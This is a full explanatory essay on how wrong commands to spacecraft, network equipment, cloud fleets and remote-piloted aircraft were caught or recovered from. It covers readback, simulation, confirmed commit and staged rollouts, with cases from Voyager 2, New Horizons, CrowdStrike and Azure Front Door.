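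Errors of this kind can also build up. Suppose a team updates 20 different emergency settings over five years, and each update has a 1% chance of being wrong. If nobody checks them, the chance that at least one is wrong after five years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If the team makes four updates a year and a yearly audit finds every error, the chance that any setting is wrong never exceeds 4%.

A spacecraft is more likely to be lost when one error both causes an emergency and disables the defence against it than when the two faults have separate causes. Suppose the chance of an emergency in a given year is 10% and the chance that the emergency settings are wrong is 1%. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.1%. Hitomi roughly fits this case, since its star-tracker trouble and its thruster table had separate causes. On Mars Global Surveyor, one bad upload both caused the emergency and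 cut off communication during it. For an error like that, the chance of losing the spacecraft is close to the chance of making the error, which in this example is 1%, ten times higher than if the faults were independent.

### Reading back the whole memory

If operators have a record of what the machine's memory should contain, they can use readback to check all of it, not only the latest command. Reading back only the addresses in Mars Global Surveyor's June command would have shown the team exactly the data it had sent, with no sign of the error. Comparing the whole memory with the record on the ground could have revealed changes in places the team had not meant to touch, provided that record did not repeat the same wrong addresses.

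*The Gaia payload uplink commanding system* (Mora, Abreu and colleagues, 2014) describes how this works on Gaia, a European satellite that mapped the stars. Each of its seven video-processing computers had about 726 kilobytes of settings in 150 tables. In a typical change, operators took one computer out of use, wrote the new tables, had it calculate a checksum, copied its memory to the ground and put it back to work. A database recorded what each table should hold and when. The team marked wrong entries as invalid but never deleted them, so it could reconstruct what it had believed the tables held on any earlier date. The system treated a command as successful unless something showed otherwise, which is risky for settings that nobody sees in use.

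Sending one of Gaia's blocks of settings to Earth at 1,000 bits per second would take about an hour and a half, and sending all 16 megabytes of its settings and related tables would take about a day and a half. A checksum is much quicker to send, but it shows only that something differs, not where.

Gaia's team had more trouble keeping the record up to date. It had designed the system for changes about once a month, but in the first months after launch there were several a week, some within hours of each other. The database fell behind, and the team processed some scientific data with the wrong settings on record and had to retract results. At times it paused processing for as long as two days to catch up. Mora and colleagues add that the work depended on a small group of people who could not stand in for one another.

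A readback also produces discrepancies, and operators have to decide what to do about each one. The Mars Global Surveyor team found a harmless difference and sent a command that was probably unnecessary. It could have noted the difference and waited for the next routine update of the angle, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

Readback would not have saved Hitomi, because the table on board matched the table the operators had sent.

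### Simulating the emergency

After the loss, JAXA ran the wrong thruster table through a simulation, and the simulated satellite spun faster and faster. The same test in February would very likely have exposed the error. Under JAXA's new rule, operators should normally use only values verified before launch, and should test any others on a simulator or something comparable before sending them. The agency also reviewed its other missions, including the Japanese orbiter of the BepiColombo mission to Mercury. Critical operations there were to begin eight years after launch, so a wrong value could go unnoticed for years.

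The test needs to include the emergency itself, which NEAR's team had left out. A simulation of Hitomi using its wheels to observe a galaxy would not have revealed the error in the thruster table, but half an hour of simulated safe mode would have. Mars Global Surveyor would have needed up to 12 hours of simulated flight, with a simulator that modelled battery temperature as well as array movement. Without the thermal model, a simulator could still have shown the array hitting its stop and the antenna facing the wrong way.

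Dennehy (2023), in *Best Practices for the Design, Development, and Operation*, a NASA guide to spacecraft guidance and control, warns that verifying and validating a complex system can take more time and money than designing it. Gravity makes it hard to test a guidance system realistically on the ground, so engineers rely on models, which someone independent must also validate. Repeating a full set of emergency tests after every small change would strain most teams, but skipping one can lead to enormous losses. JAXA had spent 31 billion yen on Hitomi, and in 2018 it began developing a replacement, XRISM, to recover the lost science (*In-orbit Performance of the Soft X-ray Imaging Telescope Xtend aboard XRISM*, 2025).

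Operators could instead test safe mode by triggering it on purpose on the machine itself. This checks the real values, but it interrupts the mission. On Hitomi, it would have started the fatal spin, and operators would have had to watch live and stop the thrusters within minutes.

### Audits and safer commands

A periodic audit checks whether a stored value still suits the machine, which a readback can't establish. A value can be correct when operators send it and become wrong later as the machine ages or changes shape. The Mars Global Surveyor board wanted such reviews. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007), the board's final report made ten key recommendations, covering procedures, design and the risks of economizing late in a mission. Audits require people who understand why each value was chosen, and extended missions tend to lose these people first through budget cuts and turnover.

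Another remedy is to stop operators from handling addresses at all, so that they can't mistype them. According to NASA officials quoted in Scientific American, Mars Global Surveyor was essentially a 1980s design, and operators of newer spacecraft send higher-level commands that leave the computer to find the data. For example, an operator could ask to change "contingency antenna angle" without entering its address.

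The software still needs a correct list of where everything is in the spacecraft's memory. In 1997 Mars Global Surveyor repeated an engine burn by mistake after its team installed new ground software a day early, which made the ground software incompatible with the software on board. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1998) concluded that command sequences must match how the spacecraft's memory is divided up. In 2006 the same spacecraft received a correction addressed to the wrong part of its memory.

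## 2015 to 2023: restoring contact after a wrong command

Operators never regained contact with Viking 1, Phobos 1, Mars Global Surveyor or Hitomi. Between 2015 and 2023, three other spacecraft went silent after wrong commands but regained contact: New Horizons after 77 minutes, CAPSTONE after more than a day and Voyager 2 after about two weeks. New Horizons and CAPSTONE restored the link by themselves. Voyager 2's operators got one command through to the spacecraft even though its antenna was not pointed at Earth.

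### New Horizons: two heavy tasks at once

New Horizons had flown for nine and a half years towards a single pass by Pluto on 14 July 2015. It could not stop or turn back, and a signal took nearly four and a half hours each way, so the spacecraft had to carry out the flyby on its own, using a stored nine-day command sequence that began on 7 July. Bowman (2023) reports in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* that the team at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built 20 versions of this sequence and rehearsed it twice in flight.

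The spacecraft had two command computers. On 3 July the team stored the sequence on the backup. At 4:21 the next morning, US Eastern time, it began sending the same sequence to the main computer, which was compressing old images to free space for new ones. Writing the sequence to permanent memory while compressing the images overloaded the processor.

NASA found a "hard-to-detect timing flaw" in the commands, but no fault in the hardware or software. Each command was valid and each task was harmless alone, but loading the sequence while the computer was busy with another task overloaded it. The team had rehearsed the flyby itself but had apparently not tried this combination.

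*The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Fountain, Kusnierkiewicz and colleagues, 2007) describes the protection that then took over. The computer in charge emits a "heartbeat" pulse every second. If the pulse stops for 180 seconds, the other computer takes control. After most serious faults, the spacecraft goes into safe mode, pointing its main antenna at Earth and transmitting at only 10 bits per second.

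The signal stopped reaching Earth at 1:54 p.m. on 4 July. Controllers first checked the ground station, the usual cause of a lost signal, and found nothing wrong. The last telemetry showed that the computer had been doing two demanding jobs. Brian Bauer, who had programmed the on-board recovery, predicted that if the computer had overloaded, the backup would start transmitting within 60 to 90 minutes, according to Nautilus' *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*. The backup's signal arrived at 3:11 p.m.

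Bowman (2020), who managed the mission's operations, recalls that a colleague had listed 249 things that could go wrong during the nine days, and the team had prepared a response to each. The list included the switch to the backup computer but not the overload that caused the 4 July failure, which nobody had predicted. The heartbeat monitor still worked because it detects that a computer has stopped, whatever the cause.

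### Reloading the flyby sequence

The team had regained contact, but the main computer had lost the flyby files, including supporting files that the team had been sending since December. The backup had its own copy of the sequence, but the team wanted to use the main computer for the Pluto flyby because it had a long record in flight and the backup needed an uplink signal of the opposite polarity. The *Nautilus* article, an excerpt from a book by Alan Stern, the mission's lead scientist, and David Grinspoon, adds that the flyby commands were coded for the main computer.

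Stern told the team to give up every observation planned before 7 July and concentrate on starting the sequence on time. There were about 71 hours between the loss of signal and the start, enough for eight round trips of 8 hours and 49 minutes. After allowing for the time to write, test and run each procedure, the team found room for only four. It planned to use three and keep one in reserve:

1. At 3:40 on the morning of 5 July the team sent commands to restore normal communications, which were about a hundred times faster than the emergency rate.
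2. It then switched control back to the main computer, which it had never done in flight. Confirmation came at 2:43 on 6 July.
3. It restored the lost files, cleared space for the new data and stopped the spacecraft's safe-mode spin so that the instruments could point at their targets.

The team tested the procedures on two simulators before sending them. Engineers had built the second from leftover parts in 2008 because Stern worried about relying on one. Stern and Grinspoon estimate that the recovery would have taken days longer with a single simulator. They write that the team finished about four hours before the sequence was due to start.

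Lakdawalla (2015) reports in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* that the mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned between 4 July and the end of the flyby, none essential to its main goals. Closer observations later made up for all of these except a last search for unknown moons, which would have been several times more sensitive than the one before. The team restarted the interrupted compression. Stern and Grinspoon write that this saved all 63 images, but Bowman reports that part of one set of data was permanently lost.

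The Space Review's *A midsummer classic* reported that Stern called the episode "our Apollo 13", a comparison that seemed to make the project manager, Glen Fountain, uncomfortable. He had reason to be, because the team had planned for such a delay. It had estimated that recovering from an unfamiliar fault at Pluto's distance would take four days. Most of the essential observations began three days before closest approach, so the team scheduled the sequence to start seven days before. If the recovery had run past 7 July, the team would have lost more observations, but probably few of the essential ones unless it ran more than four days past that date.

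From 7 July the spacecraft no longer responded to such faults by going into safe mode. In the three days around closest approach, waiting for help would have done more harm than most faults. If a computer restarted, it would return to the flyby sequence in about seven minutes, and the team had scheduled each essential observation twice, far enough apart that one restart would not ruin both. SpaceNews reported that operators could also send what Fountain called a "slam" command to force the computer back to the sequence.

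### CAPSTONE: a command that disabled the radio

CAPSTONE, a small NASA spacecraft, was on its way to test an orbit around the Moon when its operators lost contact on 4 July 2022, the day it separated from its launch vehicle. It was only about a light-second from Earth. *CAPSTONE Mission* (2022), an update from its operator, Advanced Space, describes eleven hours of normal operation, during which the spacecraft opened its solar panels, turned its antenna to Earth and communicated with a station in Madrid.

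Ground staff then noticed inconsistent measurements of the spacecraft's distance. While investigating, the operators tried to read diagnostic data from the radio and sent an improperly formatted command that disabled the radio. Fault protection should have restarted it immediately, but an error in the flight software prevented this. According to NASA, other on-board software "eventually" cleared the fault, but NASA did not explain how, or why it took so long. The company told FOX Weather that the signal returned at 7:26 a.m. Mountain time on 6 July (*NASA spacecraft remains on track for moon arrival after brief communications blackout*).

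A ground check against the command dictionary should have caught the badly formatted command, and the radio should have rejected it instead of failing. Evidently each defence was missing or failed, and the automatic restart then failed too.

The silence did little harm because the rest of the spacecraft kept working. It kept its antenna pointed towards Earth and its solar panels positioned to charge the battery, and it fired its thrusters to slow its reaction wheels. The operators postponed the first course correction from 5 to 7 July. CAPSTONE could accommodate such delays because it was taking a slow, four-month route to the Moon.

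In January 2023 CAPSTONE stopped receiving commands again. It kept sending telemetry that showed it was healthy, but operators could not command it to restart. After eleven days its command-loss timer restarted the spacecraft and restored the command link, according to NASA's *CAPSTONE to Test Technologies After Recovery from Communications Issue*.

### Voyager 2: the uncorrected version

In July 2023 Voyager 2's team wanted to point the spacecraft's antenna slightly more accurately at Earth. A review of the command found a wrong parameter, and the team corrected it in a new version. "We accidentally sent the earlier version", the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, told Cosmos. Version control at the moment of sending could have caught the mistake. Another reviewer would have added little, since the review had already found the wrong parameter.

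The operators sent the command on 21 July, according to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023). The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the operators could not detect the loss of signal for another 18.5 hours.

The antenna moved 2 degrees away from Earth. At a distance of 19.9 billion kilometres, the centre of its beam missed Earth by:

19.9 billion km × tan 2° = 0.69 billion km

That is more than four and a half times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Dodd said in an interview carried by WVTF, *NASA loses contact with Voyager Two after a programming error on Earth*, that the antenna was pointing almost at the orbit of Jupiter, which is about right. The onboard fault protection probably had no symptom to detect, since the spacecraft was facing the way its operators had told it to.

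Voyager 2 is so far south of the plane of the planets that only the 70-metre dish near Canberra can send it commands. Staff there listened for the spacecraft's carrier, the plain radio tone onto which it puts its data, and twice heard something faint. On 1 August JPL announced that several antennas had detected the carrier. It was too weak to yield data, but it showed that the spacecraft was working and on course.

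The spacecraft was due to correct its own orientation on 15 October, but the team decided not to wait. The team sent a high-power command, which JPL called a "shout", with a single instruction to turn the antenna back to Earth. DW's *Voyager 2* (2023) described the attempt as a long shot and reported Dodd as saying that the team timed it for the best conditions in the station's tracking period. Data began arriving at 12:29 a.m. Eastern time on 4 August. Since the round trip took 37 hours, the command must have left Canberra at about 11:30 a.m. Eastern time on 2 August.

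### Why a command could get through when data could not

A dish antenna concentrates radio waves into a beam, which is narrower at higher frequencies. Voyager 2 receives commands in S-band, at about 2.1 gigahertz, and returns its data in X-band, at about 8.4. Hackaday's *Voyager Command Glitch Causes Unplanned Pause In Communications* gives the widths of its two beams as 2.3 and 0.5 degrees. By convention, the width is the angle between the two edges at which the signal falls to half its strength. Near the centre of a beam, engineers estimate the loss from bad pointing with this formula:

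loss in decibels ≈ 12 × (pointing error ÷ beam width)²

A loss of 10 decibels cuts a signal to a tenth of its strength. For commands, the loss was 12 × (2 ÷ 2.3)², or about 9 decibels, so the receiver picked up roughly an eighth of the usual signal. The formula doesn't apply to the data signal, for which it gives 192 decibels, because 2 degrees is far outside the main X-band beam. Weak side beams still carry some signal at that angle, and Earth received at most about a two-hundredth of the usual strength, according to a common rule of thumb for large dishes.

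| | Commands to Voyager 2 | Data to Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Beam width | 2.3° | 0.5° |
| Signal left at 2° off | about 1/8 | about 1/200 or less |
| What operators could still change | transmitter power | number of receiving antennas, time spent listening |

The operators could make up for much of the loss in command signal strength by transmitting with more power. In *Voyager 2*, a post on a British Astronomical Association forum, James gives the power of Canberra's large transmitter as 400 kilowatts, compared with 20 at the other 70-metre stations. Even after an eightfold loss, twenty times the power would leave a signal two and a half times as strong as a 20-kilowatt station could deliver to a well-aimed antenna.

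The actual increase seems to have been smaller. Glen Nagle of the Canberra station told Cosmos that the transmission was about 250 percent stronger than normal. If he meant two and a half times the normal power, the command reached the receiver at about 31% of its usual strength (2.5 ÷ 8), and if he meant three and a half times, about 44%. An ordinary command would have arrived at 12%. The beam widths and powers come from secondary sources, and a real beam can fall off somewhat faster than the formula predicts. Still, the estimate explains why the team thought the attempt was worth making but did not count on it working.

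The operators had fewer options for improving the signal from Voyager 2, since they could not raise the spacecraft's transmitting power without a command. A receiver needs a certain amount of energy to tell each bit of data from noise, so a signal 200 times weaker can carry data only about a two-hundredth as fast. Voyager 2 could not detect that it needed to lower its data rate. A carrier contains no bits, so receivers can average it over a long time within a very narrow range of frequencies and detect it even when the data cannot be recovered.

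### Correction by the calendar

The reset due on 15 October would have come 86 days after the wrong command. Several times a year, Voyager 2 resets its orientation by finding the Sun and the bright star Canopus, working out from them where Earth should be, and turning its antenna there. Fault protection is triggered by a symptom and a command-loss timer by a long enough period without commands, but this reset is triggered by the date. It therefore works even when the spacecraft has detected nothing wrong and communication has failed in both directions. If the antenna is already pointing at Earth, the reset does no harm.

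The interval between resets limits how long a pointing error can last. If resets came every 90 days, an error at a random moment would last 45 days on average and 90 at most. More frequent resets would shorten the wait, but each one is another manoeuvre that can interrupt observations or go wrong. An operator can instead set a much shorter limit for a single risky change. Network engineers do this with "confirmed commit", which makes a device restore its old settings unless someone confirms the new ones in time. Voyager 2 would have to allow more than 37 hours for confirmation, because a signal takes about that long to travel to Earth and back.

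A scheduled reset can fail if it relies on something the wrong command has changed. The spacecraft uses the Sun and Canopus, which no command can move, but it also needs a stored record of where Earth lies in relation to them. If a bad upload had damaged that record, as one did on Viking 1, each reset would have pointed the antenna in the wrong direction again. Before the recovery, Dodd said she hoped the built-in checks would work, "but you never know 100%".

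### Operator, machine and luck

| Spacecraft | What restored contact | What remained for operators |
|---|---|---|
| New Horizons | The machine switched to its backup computer | Reloading the flyby sequence within three days |
| CAPSTONE | The machine cleared the radio fault | Recovery procedures and a delayed course correction |
| Voyager 2 | Operators sent a high-power command | Little, since the spacecraft was otherwise working normally |

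Operators did the most to restore contact with Voyager 2, but they still relied on the spacecraft to hold steady with its receiver on for nearly two weeks. New Horizons, Voyager 2 and CAPSTONE all kept their power supply, whereas SOHO and Phobos 1 lost theirs when their solar panels turned away from the Sun. New Horizons and Voyager 2 run on the heat of decaying plutonium, so they have power whichever way they face. CAPSTONE depended on sunlight, but the bad command had disabled only its radio, and its attitude control kept working.

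Luck mattered least on New Horizons, because the team had allowed days for a recovery, had a second simulator and had practised handling emergencies. The fault also happened while the spacecraft was still millions of kilometres from Pluto, where losing an observation did little harm. That timing was partly the result of planning, since the team had loaded the sequence three days before it needed it.

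CAPSTONE's operators were luckier. The routine designed to restart the radio failed, but another eventually worked, though they could do nothing to speed it up. They were also lucky in the timing, because they might have lost the mission if the same silence had come just before an engine firing that could not be delayed.

The Voyager 2 team was lucky mainly in the size of the error. By the same rough formula, a pointing error of 1 degree would have weakened commands by a factor of less than two, and an ordinary command might well have got through. At 3 degrees the factor would have been about 110, far more than a twentyfold increase in power could overcome. The team would then have had to wait until 15 October to learn whether the reset worked.

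## 2006 to 2025: staged updates and automatic rollback in large fleets

Routers direct traffic between computers, and many stand in locked rooms far from the people who configure them. One mistyped address can cut the only connection through which operators could send a correction. A router can undo the wrong command in ten minutes if its operator has arranged for that beforehand, whereas Voyager 2 would have taken 86 days to correct its own pointing.

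Unlike a spacecraft team, operators of many similar machines can also send a change to a few machines first and see what happens before sending it to the rest. Neither method requires anyone to find the error before the command goes out.

### Confirmed commit

Operators can configure routers and similar equipment remotely through NETCONF, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2006 and revised in 2011 as RFC 6241. Its "confirmed commit" works like this:

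1. The operator prepares new settings in a separate copy and tells the device to commit them subject to confirmation.
2. The device applies the settings at once and starts a timer, which runs for 600 seconds unless the operator chooses another length.
3. The operator checks that the device still answers and that traffic still flows, then sends an ordinary commit, which makes the settings permanent.
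4. If no confirmation arrives in time, the device restores the previous settings.

The standard, quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, makes the last step compulsory. *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, a guide from the router manufacturer Juniper, notes that the rollback restores access even when the change has locked the operator out.

The device also reverts if it restarts or the operator's session ends before the confirmation. This lets a locked-out operator back in sooner, but it also undoes correct changes that necessarily end the session, such as giving the device a new address. To avoid this, the operator can mark a commit as persistent and confirm it from a new session. A persistent commit can be aborted only by letting the timer run out or by cancelling it explicitly, according to *RFC 6241 Ambiguity* (Kent, 2019), a message to the standard's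 mailing list.

Confirmed commit carries out the action and then tests the result, so unlike a two-step command, it can expose a mistaken plan as well as a typing slip. But wrong settings can stay in force for up to ten minutes, which is tolerable for a router but not for an explosive bolt. The protection also depends on a proper check before the change is confirmed. A script that confirms every change a second later removes the protection, and an operator who checks only that the device answers will miss a rule that blocks everybody else.

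### A few machines first

In a staged rollout, an operator first sends a change to a small group of machines, often called the canary group. Software then counts the group's crashes, errors and slow responses. If the counts stay within limits for a set period, called the "bake time", the change goes to a larger group. Otherwise, the operator or the software rolls it back.

Suppose a faulty update would disable each of 10,000 machines, and the operator sends it to 1% of them first. If monitoring catches such a fault 90% of the time, the expected loss is:

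0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090 machines

Sending the update to all of them at once would disable 10,000. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the one time in ten when monitoring misses the fault, so better monitoring helps far more than a smaller first group:

| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 100 machines first, 90% caught | 1,090 |
| 10 machines first, 90% caught | 1,009 |
| 100 machines first, 99% caught | 199 |
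| 100 first, then 1,000 in total, 90% caught at each stage | 280 |

The last row assumes that the two checks are independent. This is no safer to assume about software than about human checkers. If both stages always miss the same faults, the expected loss is again 1,090.

The first group can also be too small to reveal a fault. If a fault affects only machines with unusual hardware, and those are one in 200, a random group of 100 has about a 39% chance of including one. Operators therefore try to put every common type of machine into the early stages.

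A machine that stores a copy of the old version can roll back on its own if some part of the machine still works well enough to make the switch. If only a central server has the old version, the machine has to be running and connected to get it back.

### Amazon S3: one mistyped input

On 28 February 2017 an authorized engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), following an established procedure, meant to remove a few servers from S3, which stores files for other companies' websites and software. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, one input to the command was wrong, so the tool also removed much more important servers, including many that tracked where every stored object was.

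The tool had no rate limit and no minimum number of servers that each subsystem had to keep. A rate limit slows a wrong command so that somebody can see the first effects and stop it, whereas a minimum works even if nobody notices the mistake. If a subsystem needs 80 of its 100 servers, the tool should reject a command to remove 30. Checking the command's form could not have caught the error, because removing servers was routine and S3 could normally lose many without customers noticing.

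Reversing the error took 4 hours and 17 minutes, from 9:37 in the morning until 1:54 in the afternoon. Two subsystems needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in that time, and the restart and safety checks took longer than expected. For the first two hours, AWS could not properly update its public status page because the tool for editing it depended on S3.

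AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. It also audited its other tools, brought forward work to divide S3 into smaller parts that engineers can restart separately, and spread the tool for editing the status page across several regions.

### Facebook: the way in was down too

On 4 October 2021 a Facebook engineer issued a command to assess the spare capacity of the company's backbone, the long-distance network that joins its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. Facebook (2021) said that its systems audit such commands, but a bug stopped the audit tool from blocking this one. The company has not identified the command or the bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a spokesman said there was nothing to add.

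An automatic safeguard then made matters worse. Facebook's name servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, stopped announcing themselves to the internet whenever they lost contact with the data centres. When one site fails, this sends traffic to the others, but this time every site lost contact at once and all of them withdrew. Users' devices could no longer look up Facebook's addresses, even though the name servers were still running. Many of the tools that engineers used to investigate outages failed for the same reason.

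The separate "out-of-band" network that engineers used to reach equipment when the main one failed was also down. They had to go to the data centres in person, where strict physical security delayed them and the routers were hard to modify even by hand. Data Center Dynamics reported that the outage lasted seven hours.

Facebook lacked a working check and, more seriously, a connection to the routers that would keep working when the backbone failed. A timed automatic rollback might have restored the link within minutes, provided the command had changed settings that the routers could restore. Once the backbone was up, engineers brought services back gradually, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have damaged equipment or caused more crashes. Regular drills had prepared them for this, though none had simulated losing the whole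 backbone. Facebook promised better testing and drills, and defended its strict security as worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

### CrowdStrike: staged software, unstaged data

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. Before July 2024 it released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent small files of detection rules, called Rapid Response Content, to all customers at once so that the software could respond quickly to new threats.

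CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company sent out a faulty file at 04:09 Universal Time on 19 July and reverted it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a latent error in the program released in February. One part of the software expected 21 inputs for a certain kind of rule, but another part supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for input 21, so the program never tried to read it. A rule in the July file specified a value, which made the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The file had passed validation because the validator was also written as if 21 inputs would be supplied.

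Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but many others crashed at every start before they could download the correction, and staff had to repair those by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that the number of the company's Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97% of its level in the week before the update by 24 July, and to about 99% by 29 July. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was complete by about 29 July, roughly ten days after the update.

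Releasing the file in stages would have limited the damage to the first group of machines. If the program had kept a copy of the previous file and loaded it after a crash, machines could have recovered by themselves. CrowdStrike began sending new rules to a small canary group first, then to successively larger groups, with a wait between groups to watch for problems and a rollback if any appear. It also gave customers control over when they receive new rules, made the program check the length of its list, and began testing every new rule in the part of the program that had crashed.

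The company emphasized that the file was configuration data, not code. Data can send a program down a path that no test has covered, yet operators tend to treat it as safer than code. Google had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. According to its report, quoted in Willison (2025), Google had released new code region by region, but nothing in the rollout exercised the faulty part. Later, a policy entry with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and made the code crash everywhere. Google had built an off-switch for the new code. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished applying the switch within 40, according to the company's account quoted in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025).

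Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, had similar failures that autumn. Cloudflare (2025) reported that on 18 November a file used to detect bots doubled in size after a database change, and its network began to fail. According to InfoQ (2026), the disruption lasted two hours and ten minutes, and a second outage on 5 December affected about 28% of applications for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's software updates had to pass health checks, but in both cases a configuration change reached the whole network in seconds. Cloudflare conceded that such speed is rarely necessary and began to stage configuration changes too.

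### Azure Front Door: the fault that waited

Microsoft staged its configuration changes but still had a worldwide outage on 29 October 2025. The outage affected Azure Front Door, which directs traffic to customers' applications through more than 200 sites around the world. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe a system that sent each change through several groups of servers and stopped if errors or delays rose. When a change had reached every site, the system saved the resulting configuration as the "last known good" version for automatic rollback.

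On 29 October a series of customer changes, processed by two versions of Microsoft's software, produced settings that the servers could not handle safely. The servers loaded them without trouble and crashed only later, when a background task cleared old settings from memory. By then the change had passed every health check, reached servers worldwide and replaced the last known good copy.

Microsoft's rollout did not wait long enough for the fault to appear. It aimed to reach every site in five to ten minutes, because customers expect their changes to take effect quickly. Recovery was far slower. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Azure Front Door* that another defect discarded the settings stored on each server, so the servers had to rebuild hundreds of thousands of customers' settings from scratch, which took about four and a half hours. The Stack reported that Microsoft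 needed more than eight hours to end the outage completely.

Microsoft blocked customer changes until 5 November while it added safeguards. It made servers finish all processing, including cleanup, before reporting that a change had worked, and it added stages and longer waits. A rollout then took about 45 minutes, but the company had cut this to about 20 by March 2026. Each server also gained a separate process, the "Food Taster", that loads every new configuration first and serves no customers. In a drill in January 2026, engineers gave this process a bad configuration. The process crashed, and the system halted the update within about five seconds without affecting any traffic. Microsoft also moved some of its own critical services to a separate fleet that runs on a configuration one day old, which leaves a day for slow faults to show up elsewhere.

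Three weeks before the October 29 outage, Microsoft's protection system blocked a bad configuration during staging. Engineers then bypassed the system while cleaning up stuck data by hand, and the fault spread to sites in Europe and Africa. Cleanup now has to pass through the same stages as any other change.

### Trial runs on Mars and at the edge of the solar system

Spacecraft teams apply the same methods to one or two machines. After Curiosity landed on Mars in August 2012, its team replaced the landing software with a version for driving and using the arm. The team started the rover's main computer on the new version for a trial, which engineers called a "toe dip", and kept the old version in storage. A restart during the trial would have brought back the old version without a command from Earth. The team made the new version permanent only after the trial went well, then repeated the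 process on the backup computer.

A restart is a convenient trigger for rollback because many software faults end in one. It does not protect against software that keeps running but does the wrong thing, such as pointing the antenna away from Earth, so a team also needs a trigger that fires when commands stop arriving, such as a command-loss timer.

In October 2023, NASA tried a patch for both Voyagers on Voyager 2 first, because Voyager 1 is farther away and its data are more valuable. NASA had restored contact with Voyager 2 less than three months earlier. The patch was meant to prevent a fault that occurred in 2022, when Voyager 1's attitude-control computer began garbling its status data by sending them through an on-board computer that had failed long before. NASA acknowledged that the patch might overwrite essential code, as the battery update had on Viking 1. The team planned to upload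 the patch and read back the memory on 20 October, then send a command on 28 October to check whether the patch worked.

Staging protects less when there are few machines. If a patch would destroy any spacecraft that ran it, and the team had a 90% chance of noticing in time to spare the second, trying it on one Voyager first would cut the expected loss from 2 spacecraft to 1.1. Most missions have no twin spacecraft and must rely on a testbed.

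### Slow faults, false health and lasting effects

Operators can find rare faults sooner in a fleet than in a single machine because a fleet accumulates operating time faster. Suppose each machine enters its emergency mode once in ten years on average, and an update has damaged the emergency settings. A week's trial on one machine has about a 0.2% chance of revealing the fault. The same trial on 100 machines has about a 17% chance, so it will usually miss the fault too. The error on Mars Global Surveyor went unnoticed for five months, far longer than the day that Microsoft's separate fleet allows.

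Health checks can also measure the wrong thing. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an update to pairs of network gateways on 30 September 2026. Software marked the first gateway in a pair healthy before it had recovered its routing data. The update then moved on to the second, so some customers lost their connection entirely. After about half an hour of failed attempts to fetch the data, the gateways loaded stored copies of the last known good settings and recovered without help. Engineers were still looking for the cause of the wider fault.

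A day earlier, at a Microsoft data-centre region in Sweden, an automatic check had restarted servers because they could not reach a database. The database was healthy, but the servers had run out of network connections, and each restart pushed more work onto the others. The service began to recover only when engineers stopped the check from testing the database connection. Like Facebook's name servers, each machine responded to a shared problem as if the fault were local. A cap on how many machines may restart or withdraw at once guards against this.

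Rollback restores settings and software, but it can't return fuel to a tank or recall a payment, and a company that withdraws a faulty AI model can't undo what people have already done on its advice. Even software may be impossible to roll back if the new version has converted stored records to a format the old version can't read. Careful teams make such a change in two steps. They first release a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one, and they begin writing the new format only when every machine can read it. They can then reverse either step, because the previous version can still read the stored records.

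## 2006 to 2026: remote pilots and robotaxi assistants

A person directing a drone or a driverless car usually sees the effect of a command within seconds, but the vehicle keeps moving while they work out how to correct an error, and a crash can't be undone. Some vehicles carry out the person's commands directly, while others drive themselves and request advice.

### Nogales: one lever with two jobs

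On 25 April 2006 a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan, crashed at night near Nogales, Arizona, within about 90 metres of a house. Nobody was hurt. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the aircraft, and pilots from its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it from a ground station at an army airfield. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the pilot had accidentally cut off the fuel while changing consoles.

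As NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains, the station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one while a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could fly from the camera console instead, which changed what one of its levers did:

| Lever position | When the console runs the camera | When the console flies the aircraft |
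|---|---|---|
| Forward | Widens the camera's iris | Opens the fuel valve |
| Middle | Locks the iris | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine |
| Back | Narrows the iris | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. The checklist therefore required pilots to set the camera console's levers to match their own before transferring control, which meant moving this lever forward.

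Shortly after 3 a.m., the pilot's console froze. He told investigators that he was in a "hurry" and did not use the checklist, according to *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, a copy of the NTSB's findings. He transferred control to another console, where a lever was still in the correct position for operating the camera. Once that console controlled the aircraft, the lever's position became a command to close the fuel valve, and the engine stopped.

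The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever, and 27 on the Predator B. CBP had approved him on condition that an instructor was in the ground station, but the instructor was in another building. The consoles had also locked up nine times in three months, including twice just before this flight, and staff cleared the lockups by restarting the equipment without finding the cause.

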